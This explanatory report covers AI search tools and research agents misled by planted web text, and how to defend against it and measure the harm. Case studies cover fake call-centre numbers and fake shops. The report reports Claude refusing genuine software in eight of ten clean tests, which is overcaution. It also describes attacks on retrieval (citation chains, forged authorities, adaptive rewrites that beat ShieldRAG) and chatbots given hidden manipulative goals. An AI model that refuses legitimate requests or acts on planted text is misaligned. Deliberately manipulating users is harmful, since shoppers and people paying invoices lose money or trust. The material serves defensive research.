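The 1.7% in Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) amounts to about 49 answers. In one case, Copilot's first link for Wells Fargo led to a fake login page for the bank. In another, an AI search tool gave a fake shop as the official website of the retailer Kohl's. The answers contained about seven links each, and 0.28% of the links were malicious, so someone who picked a link at random would reach a malicious page about once in 360 tries. However, people probably choose the first link more often than the others.

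Netcraft takes these results as confirmation that criminals are using GEO. The fake pages were deliberate, but their makers may not have designed them for AI tools. A phishing page that ranks well in ordinary search can end up in an AI answer without extra effort. The results also don't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. In 2025, Netcraft found that brands did not control 34% of the sites that AI assistants cited for them, but that figure included unclaimed addresses with no page that could steal a password.

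Podqi found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers that showed a risky shop recommended it, which is about one in twenty of all the answers. Another 34% gave the link without comment, and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT warned people most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky shop.

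A bad recommendation does not prove that anyone manipulated the tool. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that the tools sometimes made up regional shops for brands that have none, which were the models' own mistakes. Questions about regional sites and international delivery also produced more risky links than average, at 16%. An abandoned address may become dangerous only later, when a fraudster buys it. In one example, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. It is unclear from the example whether the site's owner had done anything to cause this.

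Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones. This fits the results of Luo and Chen, whose fake brands did best in categories where models had little knowledge of the real brands. The share of answers with a risky shop fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of testing, both in September, so the overall figure may be out of date. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their protections, and Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests.

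The 1.7% and 9% figures differ at least partly because the companies asked about different brands and counted different risks. Netcraft asked about some of the world's largest brands and counted only malicious links, while Podqi included smaller brands and a wider range of risks. Both companies wrote the questions themselves, so the tests involved no real shoppers and recorded no losses.

### People who called a false number

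In one of the clearest cases with a named victim, Alex Rivlin wanted to phone the cruise company Royal Caribbean but couldn't find a number in its app. Google's AI summary gave him a fraudster's number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* records that Rivlin called the number, gave an impostor his credit card details, and later found $768 in fraudulent charges. Notebookcheck reports, however, that the card company blocked the charges and that he lost no money.

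This false number probably came from planted text rather than a model's mistake. ChatGPT gave the same number, and OpenAI's reply refers to web pages containing it, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Many of those pages appeared to be gone by then, but OpenAI said its tool could take time to reflect this. Google said it had acted on several of the examples the newspaper had found.

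Other reports suggest that people besides Rivlin have had similar experiences. Notebookcheck mentions a Reddit user who got a scam number for Southwest Airlines from Google's AI summary. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes chatbots and search engines sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that travellers have lost thousands of dollars to fake call-centre numbers.

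Fake shops and downloads can reach people the same way. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT was linking to copies of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. According to TechSpot, such sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. Microsoft reported, according to TechRadar, that criminals had tricked AI tools into recommending malicious websites. Both findings connect AI answers to working frauds, but a list of victims would not show how many reached the sites through a chatbot.

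Some of the largest individual losses have no clear connection to AI advice. AARP, an American organization for older people, describes a man named Steve who sent fraudsters $34,000 in Bitcoin after calling a planted number he thought was Amazon's. AARP does not say that an AI tool gave him the number. Tech Edition (2025) reports that a 65-year-old man lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for the call centre of Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. The article is about Google's AI Mode, which listed misleading numbers for Swiggy, but the man may have found his number in an ordinary search result.

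Not every wrong number comes from a fraudster. One of the numbers AI Mode listed belonged to Swiggy's own service for new business partners. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI tools 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The 36% in the title is not a fraud rate, because a wrong number might be out of date or belong to another department.

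### Comparison with ordinary search

Fake customer-service numbers were a problem before AI answers became common. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in a list of related questions near the top of Google's results. People who knew Google well needed about 22 minutes to make it highlight a fake business number.

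The harm that AI answers add is the difference between two amounts:

added loss = loss with AI answers − loss with ordinary search

If Rivlin would have found and called the same number through an ordinary search, the AI summary misled him but did not add to his loss. To estimate how much harm AI tools add, researchers would have to put the same questions to AI tools and ordinary search engines at the same time, then follow what people did. The Netcraft and Podqi figures cover only AI tools, so they don't allow that comparison.

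The evidence is mixed on whether AI search is easier to manipulate than traditional search. Search specialists told Germain that the tricks now working on AI tools are too basic to fool a search engine. But Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search manipulation. In the same study, methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. A very low rate can still be low after doubling, so this result does not establish that AI search is more dangerous overall.

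The added harm may also depend on what the user asks. Germain argues that someone who finds a boast on a person's own website can see who is boasting, while an AI tool repeats the boast as its own statement. This argument is strong when the user asks for product recommendations, because many shoppers would be more careful if they knew the seller wrote the page. It is weaker for phone numbers, because a highlighted search result can also present a false number as if it were official.

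### Why the number of victims is unknown

National fraud figures are too broad to measure the harm caused by AI advice. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses in the United States at a record $15.9 billion, while estimates of the true annual figure go above $500 billion, but these totals cover scams of every kind. Sohail's *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (2026) puts American losses to scams that use AI at nearly $1 billion, but scammers can use AI to deceive people who have never asked a chatbot for advice.

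Publicity can make steered answers seem more common than they are. Germain's hot dog test appears in both Netcraft's report and Landymore's article about Podqi, so readers may see one harmless experiment cited several times as evidence of a trend. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes misled consumers and poisoned training data. But the Apollo-9 had no customers, and a chatbot that changes its recommendations within hours is almost certainly reading new web pages, not learning from new training data. Counts of attempts, such as Microsoft's 50 or so memory prompts, can also mislead because they are not counts of steered decisions.

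The way people respond to scam victims can also hide real losses. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) draws on interviews with almost five dozen scam victims, many of whom had faced ridicule from friends and family or dismissive police. One man lost $800,000 to a woman he had met online, who turned out not to exist. He says he tried to report it to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it.

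Victims of steered advice also have to realize that something went wrong before they can report it. Rivlin saw the charges on his card, but someone who buys a useless sleep supplement may blame their own body or decide that supplements don't work. Even a buyer who regrets the purchase has little reason to suspect a forum comment that only the agent read. If the seller's claims were true but one-sided, there may be no crime to report.

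When a victim does report a loss, investigators may be unable to trace it to the advice, because the chatbot company has the conversation, the phone company has the call record, and the bank has the payment record. A bank that sees a transfer to a fake shop cannot tell whether its customer came from ChatGPT, an advertisement or a friend's message. The evidence can also disappear. Once a website removes the planted text and the AI tool updates its information, an investigator who asks the victim's question again may get the correct phone number.

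## Defences and what they cost

Because losses from steered advice are so hard to trace afterwards, much depends on preventing them. Developers can intervene when an agent chooses its sources, weighs the evidence or writes its answer, or when the user reads that answer. Most defences researchers have tested either miss much of the planted text or discard good advice along with the bad.

Two common safeguards do almost nothing against false evidence. Removing write permissions limits what an agent can do after it has accepted false information from a page, but it can still give the user bad advice. Prompt injection filters look for commands, so they miss a false claim about a clinical trial.

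Filters for odd-looking text don't help much either. In the Cornell Tech study, Zhang and colleagues tested filters that discard text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such filters can catch the garbled passages that some automated attacks produce. But snippets with planted text were slightly more predictable than ordinary ones, so the filters would tend to discard genuine comments first. Checking the finished report for tampering also failed, because a steered report closely resembled the clean report on the same question.

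### Choosing which pages to read

A developer can stop an agent from reading pages that ordinary account holders can edit. Zhang and colleagues gave the research agent Co-STORM a blocklist of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This blocks their attack completely, because they altered only pages on those platforms. To measure the drawbacks, they ran all 176 questions with and without the blocklist. With it, Co-STORM retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had an average of 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. It did not search more to make up for the missing pages.

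The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured was small. A model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coverage and depth, and the average was 4.26 with the blocklist and 4.30 without it. The researchers argue that these grades mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes, not the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible for questions such as how to cancel Xfinity, where people who have done it may be the best source.

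A blocklist also covers only the sites that someone has thought to include. Liu and colleagues got invented articles into AI answers through the Chinese portal Sohu, which is not among the eight platforms. A more selective approach is to have a model screen each search result for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only user-generated pages, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They did not measure how much planted text it would catch.

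Another option is to keep every page but change the order. In FORGE, the fake-brand test, Luo and Chen put pages from licensed media and brands first, shops next and user-generated pages last. Across six open-weights models, this cut the share of answers recommending the fake brand by about a sixth, from 50.4% to 42.1%, without removing any genuine recommendations.

Re-ranking might work better against a real attacker than it did in Luo and Chen's test. They altered the first three pages for each product regardless of who could edit them. By their figures for each position, only about one of the three was user-generated on average (0.524 + 0.253 + 0.236 ≈ 1.0). Re-ranking moved that page down but could leave altered media and shop pages, which an outsider could rarely edit, near the top. They did not test an attacker who could post only on user-generated sites.

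### Requiring other evidence to agree

An agent can also check whether anything else supports a recommendation before passing it on. Luo and Chen tested two filters that do this. The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears in at least four of the ten retrieved pages. The prior filter keeps a brand only if the model could have named it without seeing any pages.

| Filter | Fake brands caught | Genuine recommendations discarded | Range across models |
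|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 63% | 52–73% |
| Prior | 95% | 68% | 62–79% |

Both filters discard about two-thirds of what the user asked for. The prior filter also rejects any product released after the model's training, which defeats much of the purpose of searching. The agreement filter's 90% depends on the size of the attack. The researchers altered three pages, one short of the filter's threshold, so an attacker who altered a fourth might get through.

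Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their authors reached their views separately. Suppose a shopper thinks an unfamiliar sleep supplement has a 10% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an independent reviewer is three times as likely to praise a supplement that works as one that doesn't. After n favourable independent reviews:

odds after = odds before × 3ⁿ

Three such reviews raise the odds to 27 to 9, a 75% chance that the supplement works. But if the seller wrote all three, the multiplier is 1, because the seller would have praised the supplement whether or not it worked. The chance then stays at 10% however many pages the seller publishes.

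In SearchGEO, plain repetition did little to sway the model, but pages that only looked independent did sway it. Chen and colleagues propose that agents check whether sources are independent and trace citations back to their origin. An agent could, for example, group pages that share an owner or unusual phrases and count each group once. SearchGEO's citation chains would then count as one unsupported claim instead of three sources.

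The researchers did not test these checks. An attacker could make the common origin harder to find by rewording each page and paying for posts from established accounts on different sites. The attacker also has a cost advantage, because publishing a few extra pages is cheap, while the agent has to repeat its checks for every question.

### Defending a closed collection

A company can restrict who adds documents to its own collection, but some collections need many contributors. For these, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, propose a defence that avoids basing the final answer directly on the first texts retrieved. It has four steps:

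1. Discard texts that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many.
2. Have the model answer the question separately from each remaining text.
3. Use each of these answers to search again, leaving out the texts that produced them.
4. Have the model extract well-supported statements from the new texts and combine them with what it knows from training.

Answering from each text separately stops planted texts from reinforcing one another, and leaving those texts out of the second search keeps a planted text from being used as evidence for its own claim.

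Wei and colleagues tested the defence against three attacks and a random mixture of all three. The attacks were PoisonedRAG; SentAttack, which rewords a text to make the retriever rank it higher; and One Shot Dominance, which uses an invented chain of evidence with official-sounding endorsements. The table gives results for the mixture, using Llama-3.1-8B, 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and five planted texts per question.

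| Defence | Gave the attacker's answer | Gave the correct answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 30% | 1× |
| TrustRAG, an earlier defence | 13% | 68% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | 5% | 77% | 4.9× |
| Model answers from memory, no documents | not applicable | 81% | not given |

ShieldRAG greatly reduced the attack's success, but the model did slightly better with no documents. The defence may therefore have worked partly because the model could answer most of the questions from its training, which it could not do for questions about a company's internal affairs. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method also needs enough clean evidence in the collection, and a company may have only one document that gives the right bank details.

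An attacker who knows how ShieldRAG works can weaken it. On the harder HotpotQA questions, the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27% when the attacker knew the word-overlap limits and could make up to ten rewrites per question. ShieldRAG also needs an average of nine model calls per question instead of one, which took about 2 seconds instead of 0.4 in the researchers' tests. Users might not mind the delay, but the company would have to pay for the extra calls.

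### Instructing the model to be sceptical

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues used guidance from OWASP, a software security organization, to write a prompt instructing the agent to examine its sources, compare them and watch for injected commands. The prompt lowered the average attack success rate on all three models they tested, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

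Luo and Chen tested a similar defence in FORGE by telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. Across 12 models, these instructions increased the share of answers recommending the fake brand by 10.5 percentage points. The share rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by about 3 points for the six open-weights models.

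The researchers suggest that the prompt made models examine a planted name they would otherwise have ignored. The wording may also have helped the attacker, because the prompt told the model to value agreement and three of the ten pages agreed on the fake brand. That can't be the whole explanation, since the SearchGEO prompt also told agents to compare sources.

The two studies conflict even on the same model. With a sceptical prompt, Gemini 3 Flash became 6.8 points less vulnerable in SearchGEO and at least 30 points more vulnerable in FORGE. This may be because only the SearchGEO agents could search again, but the prompts, attacks and scoring also differed. Developers therefore can't assume a sceptical prompt is harmless, and need to test it on the actual product.

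The software around a model can have equally uneven effects. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models in the default setup of the OpenClaw agent, forged authorities became less effective against two of them, but their success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose by 31.8 points.

### When caution rejects genuine products

A model can also wrongly reject genuine products. Chen and colleagues measured this error in their small experiment with OpenClaw add-ons. In ten scenarios where all the search results were genuine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied eight times that OpenClaw or a way to install its add-ons was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini, which was fooled by every fake add-on, gave useful answers in all ten.

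Claude's caution partly depended on what the add-on would do. The researchers changed four scenarios so that the add-on would only read information, for example summarizing flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude then stopped rejecting the genuine software, but it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases. It also accepted the genuine software in 11 clean tests of other tools, so it may have been unusually suspicious of OpenClaw.

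These numbers are small, but they show why a low attack success rate is not enough reason to recommend a defence. A fair test must also measure the false rejection rate, which is the share of genuine products tested that the defence wrongly rejects.

### Helping people check the answer

Developers can also give users something to check the answer against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

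| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the other figures. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and 30% of all answers were wrong, then:

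w = (0.3 + acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

People who saw AI explanations accepted roughly three times as many wrong answers as people who saw passages, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The explanations were probably unusually harmful because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. Passages saved time without this harm, although the full article may be better for checking long summaries.

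Truthful explanations can help people recognise better-supported answers. In Łajewska and Balog (2026), *Trust Me on This*, crowd workers judged which of two answers was more trustworthy. They picked the better-supported one in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements. Some participants preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions.

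Neither experiment tested whether people can spot a false source. Irons and colleagues asked whether an answer matched an article, and Łajewska and Balog warned people when an answer had no traceable origin. These displays protect people better against a dosage invented by the model than against a false one on a page it reads. If an agent accurately repeats a planted forum comment, its answer matches the source and has a traceable origin, so the displays could make it look more reliable.

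### Warnings about manipulation

Another approach is to monitor the conversation and warn the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels. A separate program checked for these tactics, and in some groups a cartoon dog barked when the program detected one.

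| Support | Followed the steered suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning produced a statistically significant improvement over no support. With 30 people per group, the study was too small to show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective. People also resisted manipulation without reporting that they had noticed it. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings did not increase flagging.

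The drawback was false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector raised about four alarms per person on messages that were not meant to be manipulative and about nine on messages that were, so nearly a third of the warnings were false, at least according to the script. The compliance figures cover only steered suggestions, so some of the 18-point drop may come from people becoming warier of all advice.

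Better detection might bring larger benefits. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Half of them saw notices that identified its tactics and possible motives, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the other participants' did. However, the notices relied on the chatbot's own plan, which an outside monitor would not normally see. When the researchers used an AI classifier to detect the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

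An agent misled by a planted page has no manipulative plan for a monitor to find. It may recommend the seller's supplement in a calm, well-cited answer with no flattery or pressure. The monitor might notice the extra praise that some models give fake brands, but it would have little else to detect.

### Matching the defence to the stakes

Whether a defence is worth using depends on how much a bad recommendation would cost. Ignoring the cost of running it, a filter is worth using if:

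p × r × L > d × V

Here p is the chance that planted text would cause a loss on a given request without the filter, r is the share of those losses the filter prevents, and L is the size of the loss. The filter also discards a share d of genuine recommendations, each worth V to the user.

For FORGE's agreement filter, r is about 0.90 and d about 0.63. Suppose a good kettle recommendation is worth $5 to the user and a bad one costs $30. The filter is then worthwhile only if planted text would cause a loss in more than about 12% of requests. If a good supplement recommendation is worth $20 and a bad one could lead to $5,000 in medical costs, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

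When an agent recommends kettles or restaurants, re-ranking sources and showing the relevant passages make more sense than strict filters, because they discard no recommendations and a user who still gets bad advice loses little. For questions about medicines or savings, a developer can justify limiting the agent to official sources, even if it then has to say more often that it found no good answer. This happens least on subjects that official sources cover well, such as weight-loss supplements.

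Every measured attack success rate is too high for advice that leads directly to an irreversible step, such as paying an invoice. Even with ShieldRAG, the model gave the attacker's answer to 5% of the Natural Questions in the mixed attack. An agent that supplies bank details should take them only from a record that outsiders cannot edit, and the person paying should confirm them with the supplier using contact details that did not come from the agent.

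## How to measure harm done through influence

To choose a defence by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, people need to know how often planted text would cause a loss and how large that loss would be. Nobody has measured either for a real advising agent. Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm, because steering can damage a person's reasoning without causing a loss.

### Damaged reasoning and bad results

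*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm means influencing a person by bypassing or undermining their ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. Outcome harm occurs when the influence works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

Process harm and harmful outcomes can occur separately. A shopper misled by a fake review suffers process harm but no loss if the kettle they buy is as good as the one they would have bought otherwise. An agent that repeats outdated advice from a leaflet can make someone ill even though nobody tried to manipulate them.

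Researchers often look for process harm by counting manipulative tactics in an AI system's messages, such as appeals to fear. Like monitoring the conversation, this can miss harm from planted text, because the agent's own answer may contain no such tactics. A better test is whether people would abandon their reasons for a choice after learning where the planted claim came from.

### The European Union's test

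Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Process harm alone does not trigger the ban. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects, partly because researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, and partly because small individual harms can add up across a society.

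The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list factors for judging whether harm is significant, including how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or irreversible. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. These factors suit bad advice better than most published risk tiers do, because they concern what happens to the person. But the effect on each individual must also be material. If a planted page costs 10,000 shoppers $2 each, they lose $20,000 in total, but probably none of them has suffered significant harm.

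It is unclear whether the ban covers an agent misled by a stranger's page. Under *Recital 29*, in the Act's introductory text, the ban can apply even if the company intended no harm, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude distortions from outside factors that the company can neither control nor reasonably foresee. The guidelines also suggest that a system may not be using a deceptive technique if it gives false information incidentally, particularly if it has safeguards and isn't used in sensitive areas such as health. A company could argue that a planted comment is an outside factor, though a regulator could reply that companies can now foresee such comments because researchers have published so many attacks.

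Regulators have done little to show which argument would win. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the guidelines are not binding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities could enforce the ban from August 2, 2025, but had announced no action by early 2026.

EU consumer law may apply more easily to the seller who planted the text. The guidelines cite a court ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. That ruling could cover a page that reports only the favourable trials.

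### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. They did this in one of three ways:

- talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics
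- talking to the same model with a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and with orders not to deceive
- turning over information cards that favoured one side.

The researchers then tested whether participants would act on their views. In the health studies, people compared two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that could cause morning grogginess and a slower one that was less likely to. They could give up part of their bonus for what they believed was a trial supply. In the finance studies, they could stake a bonus on their chosen investments, and in the policy studies, they could donate it to a campaign group.

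The model was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. In health, where it was least effective, neither version significantly changed what people did, and the version without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. This may be because the health cards looked like reviews from other users, which made them unusually persuasive.

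Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its messages contained at least one such tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on participants' beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to guilt more often when a participant was already resisting.

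A company therefore can't estimate outcome harm by counting tactics. It also can't assume that a result from one country applies elsewhere, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The study measured influence more directly than harm. Each choice of supplement involved a trade-off, so someone who changed their mind was not necessarily worse off. The cards were one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, not the full effect of steering. The main results are odds ratios, which don't show how many people changed their minds. Doubling the odds of a choice could raise its share from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%.

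### A formula for expected harm

To estimate total losses, researchers need to know how many choices changed and what each change cost. The following formula is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard:

expected harm = queries × exposure × endorsement × uptake × loss

- Queries: the number of requests in a given period.
- Exposure: the share of requests for which the agent receives the planted text.
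- Endorsement: how much more often the agent recommends the planted product after receiving the text than in a clean run on the same questions.
- Uptake: how much more often people choose the product when the agent recommends it than when it does not.
- Loss: the average cost to a person whose choice changed, compared with what they would otherwise have chosen.

The formula subtracts the clean baselines to exclude outcomes that would have happened without planted text. An agent never recommends an invented supplement without planted text, so the supplement's baseline is essentially zero. But the agent might already recommend a real hotel 30% of the time. If planted text raises that to 50%, the endorsement figure is 20 percentage points.

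The 71.7% compliance rate that Poonsiriwong and colleagues found among people who had no support is also higher than uptake, because it includes choices those people would have made anyway.

Suppose an agent answers 10,000 questions about supplements while a planted comment is online. At the 10% rate from the supplement test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent would give 1,000 steered answers.

Salvi and colleagues found that uptake was 6.8 percentage points above chance for their neutral chatbot and 41.2 points for their persuasive one. If uptake were in that range, the 1,000 answers would change between 68 and 412 choices. Assuming an average loss of $20 per changed choice, the expected harm would be between $1,360 and $8,240.

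These numbers depend on the baseline. Chance is a fair baseline here because the software picked the sponsored books at random. If the baseline were the shop's search engine, which also listed sponsored books first, uptake would be 4.4 to 38.8 points, and the number of changed choices would be 44 to 388.

### Why rates from different studies do not strictly multiply

The example only illustrates the formula. In an actual estimate, each rate would have to be measured on the cases left by the previous step. The 10% combines exposure and endorsement on the same questions, but the uptake figures come from people who were choosing e-books and never saw the supplement reports.

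Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when two rates vary together:

average(A × B) = average(A) × average(B) + covariance(A, B)

The covariance is positive if A tends to be high when B is high, and negative if A tends to be low when B is high. Suppose half of all questions are about supplements and half are about phones. The agent endorses planted products for 20% of supplement questions and no phone questions, and uptake is 40% for supplements and 10% for phones. Multiplying the averages, 10% and 25%, gives 2.5% of choices changed, but the true figure is (0.20 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.10) / 2 = 4%.

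Endorsement and uptake may well rise and fall together, because unfamiliar products are hard for both models and shoppers to judge. Uptake may fall as the potential loss rises if people check expensive decisions more carefully. The true figure could therefore fall outside the range of 68 to 412.

### When the advice is a number

Uptake works for a choice between products, which a person either makes or does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For amounts, such as how much to invest, researchers often use the weight of advice:

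weight of advice = (final amount − initial amount) / (advised amount − initial amount)

Suppose someone plans to put $2,000 into a new fund, an agent suggests $6,000, and the person invests $4,000. The weight of advice is (4,000 − 2,000) / (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they followed it completely.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice even when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Many of these studies involved estimates with little at stake, such as the distance between two cities, so people might weigh advice about their savings differently.

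If people give clean and poisoned advice the same weight, the effect of planted text on the final amount is:

change in final amount = weight × (poisoned advice − clean advice)

If a planted page raises the suggested investment from $3,000 to $6,000, a weight of 0.37 means people put an average of $1,110 more in the fund.

This average could result from very different behaviour. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that an average weight of 0.3 can come from someone who fully adopts the advice 30% of the time and ignores it the rest. Similarly, the $1,110 could mean that everyone invested somewhat more, or that 37% of people invested $3,000 more and the others changed nothing. In their experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured pixels, and most blended the advice with their own estimate. How the extra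 investment is distributed matters when large losses do disproportionate damage, as they would to someone investing next month's rent.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight of advice is also unreliable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. Someone who planned to invest $5,900, heard $6,000 and invested $6,200 has a weight of 3, despite adding only $300. Many people consult an agent because they have no initial estimate, and asking for one could make them think more independently than usual. Comparing the final amounts in a clean group and a poisoned group avoids these problems.

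Researchers can measure reliance on longer advice by how closely a person's final text resembles it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 53% of the plans people submitted after requesting AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they declined advice. But similarity is a poor guide to harm, because a copied plan may be excellent, and a single wrong bank account number in an otherwise original plan could be very costly.

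### What the person gave up

The loss is the value of the option the person gave up because of the planted text, minus the value of what they got:

loss = value(choice after clean advice) − value(choice after poisoned advice)

Both values should reflect the person's own preferences. A cheap, noisy fan may suit someone who cares mainly about price, but not a light sleeper. The person also has to judge the options with accurate information, because a buyer who still believes an invented trial will overvalue the supplement.

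Salvi and colleagues offered participants a book or $1, then repeated the offer after telling them about the sponsorship. This is a useful starting point, but it shows only whether someone values the book above or below $1. In a pilot that offered $2, people almost always took the money. This suggests that steering someone from one book to another usually cost them less than $2, even though the persuasive chatbot changed many choices. High uptake can therefore occur with very little outcome harm.

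What people say they prefer can also change from one questionnaire to the next. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from language models, used a survey in which the correlation between people's repeated answers about risk tolerance was only 0.47. Stable facts in their profiles predicted 21% of the variation in the answers. From these figures, the audit calculates how far a change in someone's answer should change an estimate of their true attitude:

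(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

If a person's answer rises by one level, the estimate of their lasting preference should rise by only a third of a level. A trial that relied on a single answer could therefore mistake a passing mood for a lasting preference, and record a loss when the person chose differently. It would help to ask each person twice before giving advice. Researchers could also subtract the apparent losses in a clean group, which come from the same noise.

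Researchers can measure some losses without a questionnaire. If someone pays a fraudster's invoice, the loss is the amount the bank cannot recover. The harm from a delayed diagnosis is much harder to express in money, and researchers should report it separately instead of including it in an average.

### What averages miss

The same expected harm can come from different patterns of failure. Suppose 10,000 users each have an independent 10% chance of getting a steered answer. The number of steered answers will nearly always be close to 1,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 30. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a single page misleads all 10,000 users and a 90% chance that it misleads nobody. The average is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is 3,000.

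Real agents fall between these extremes. Since research agents return to the same forum threads for many questions, one edit can mislead many people before anyone reports a problem. Averages across topics also hide differences. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the research agent STORM named the invented roadside-assistance service in every report for which it received the altered snippet, but never named the invented cryptocurrency. Each topic had few such reports, so these rates are uncertain.

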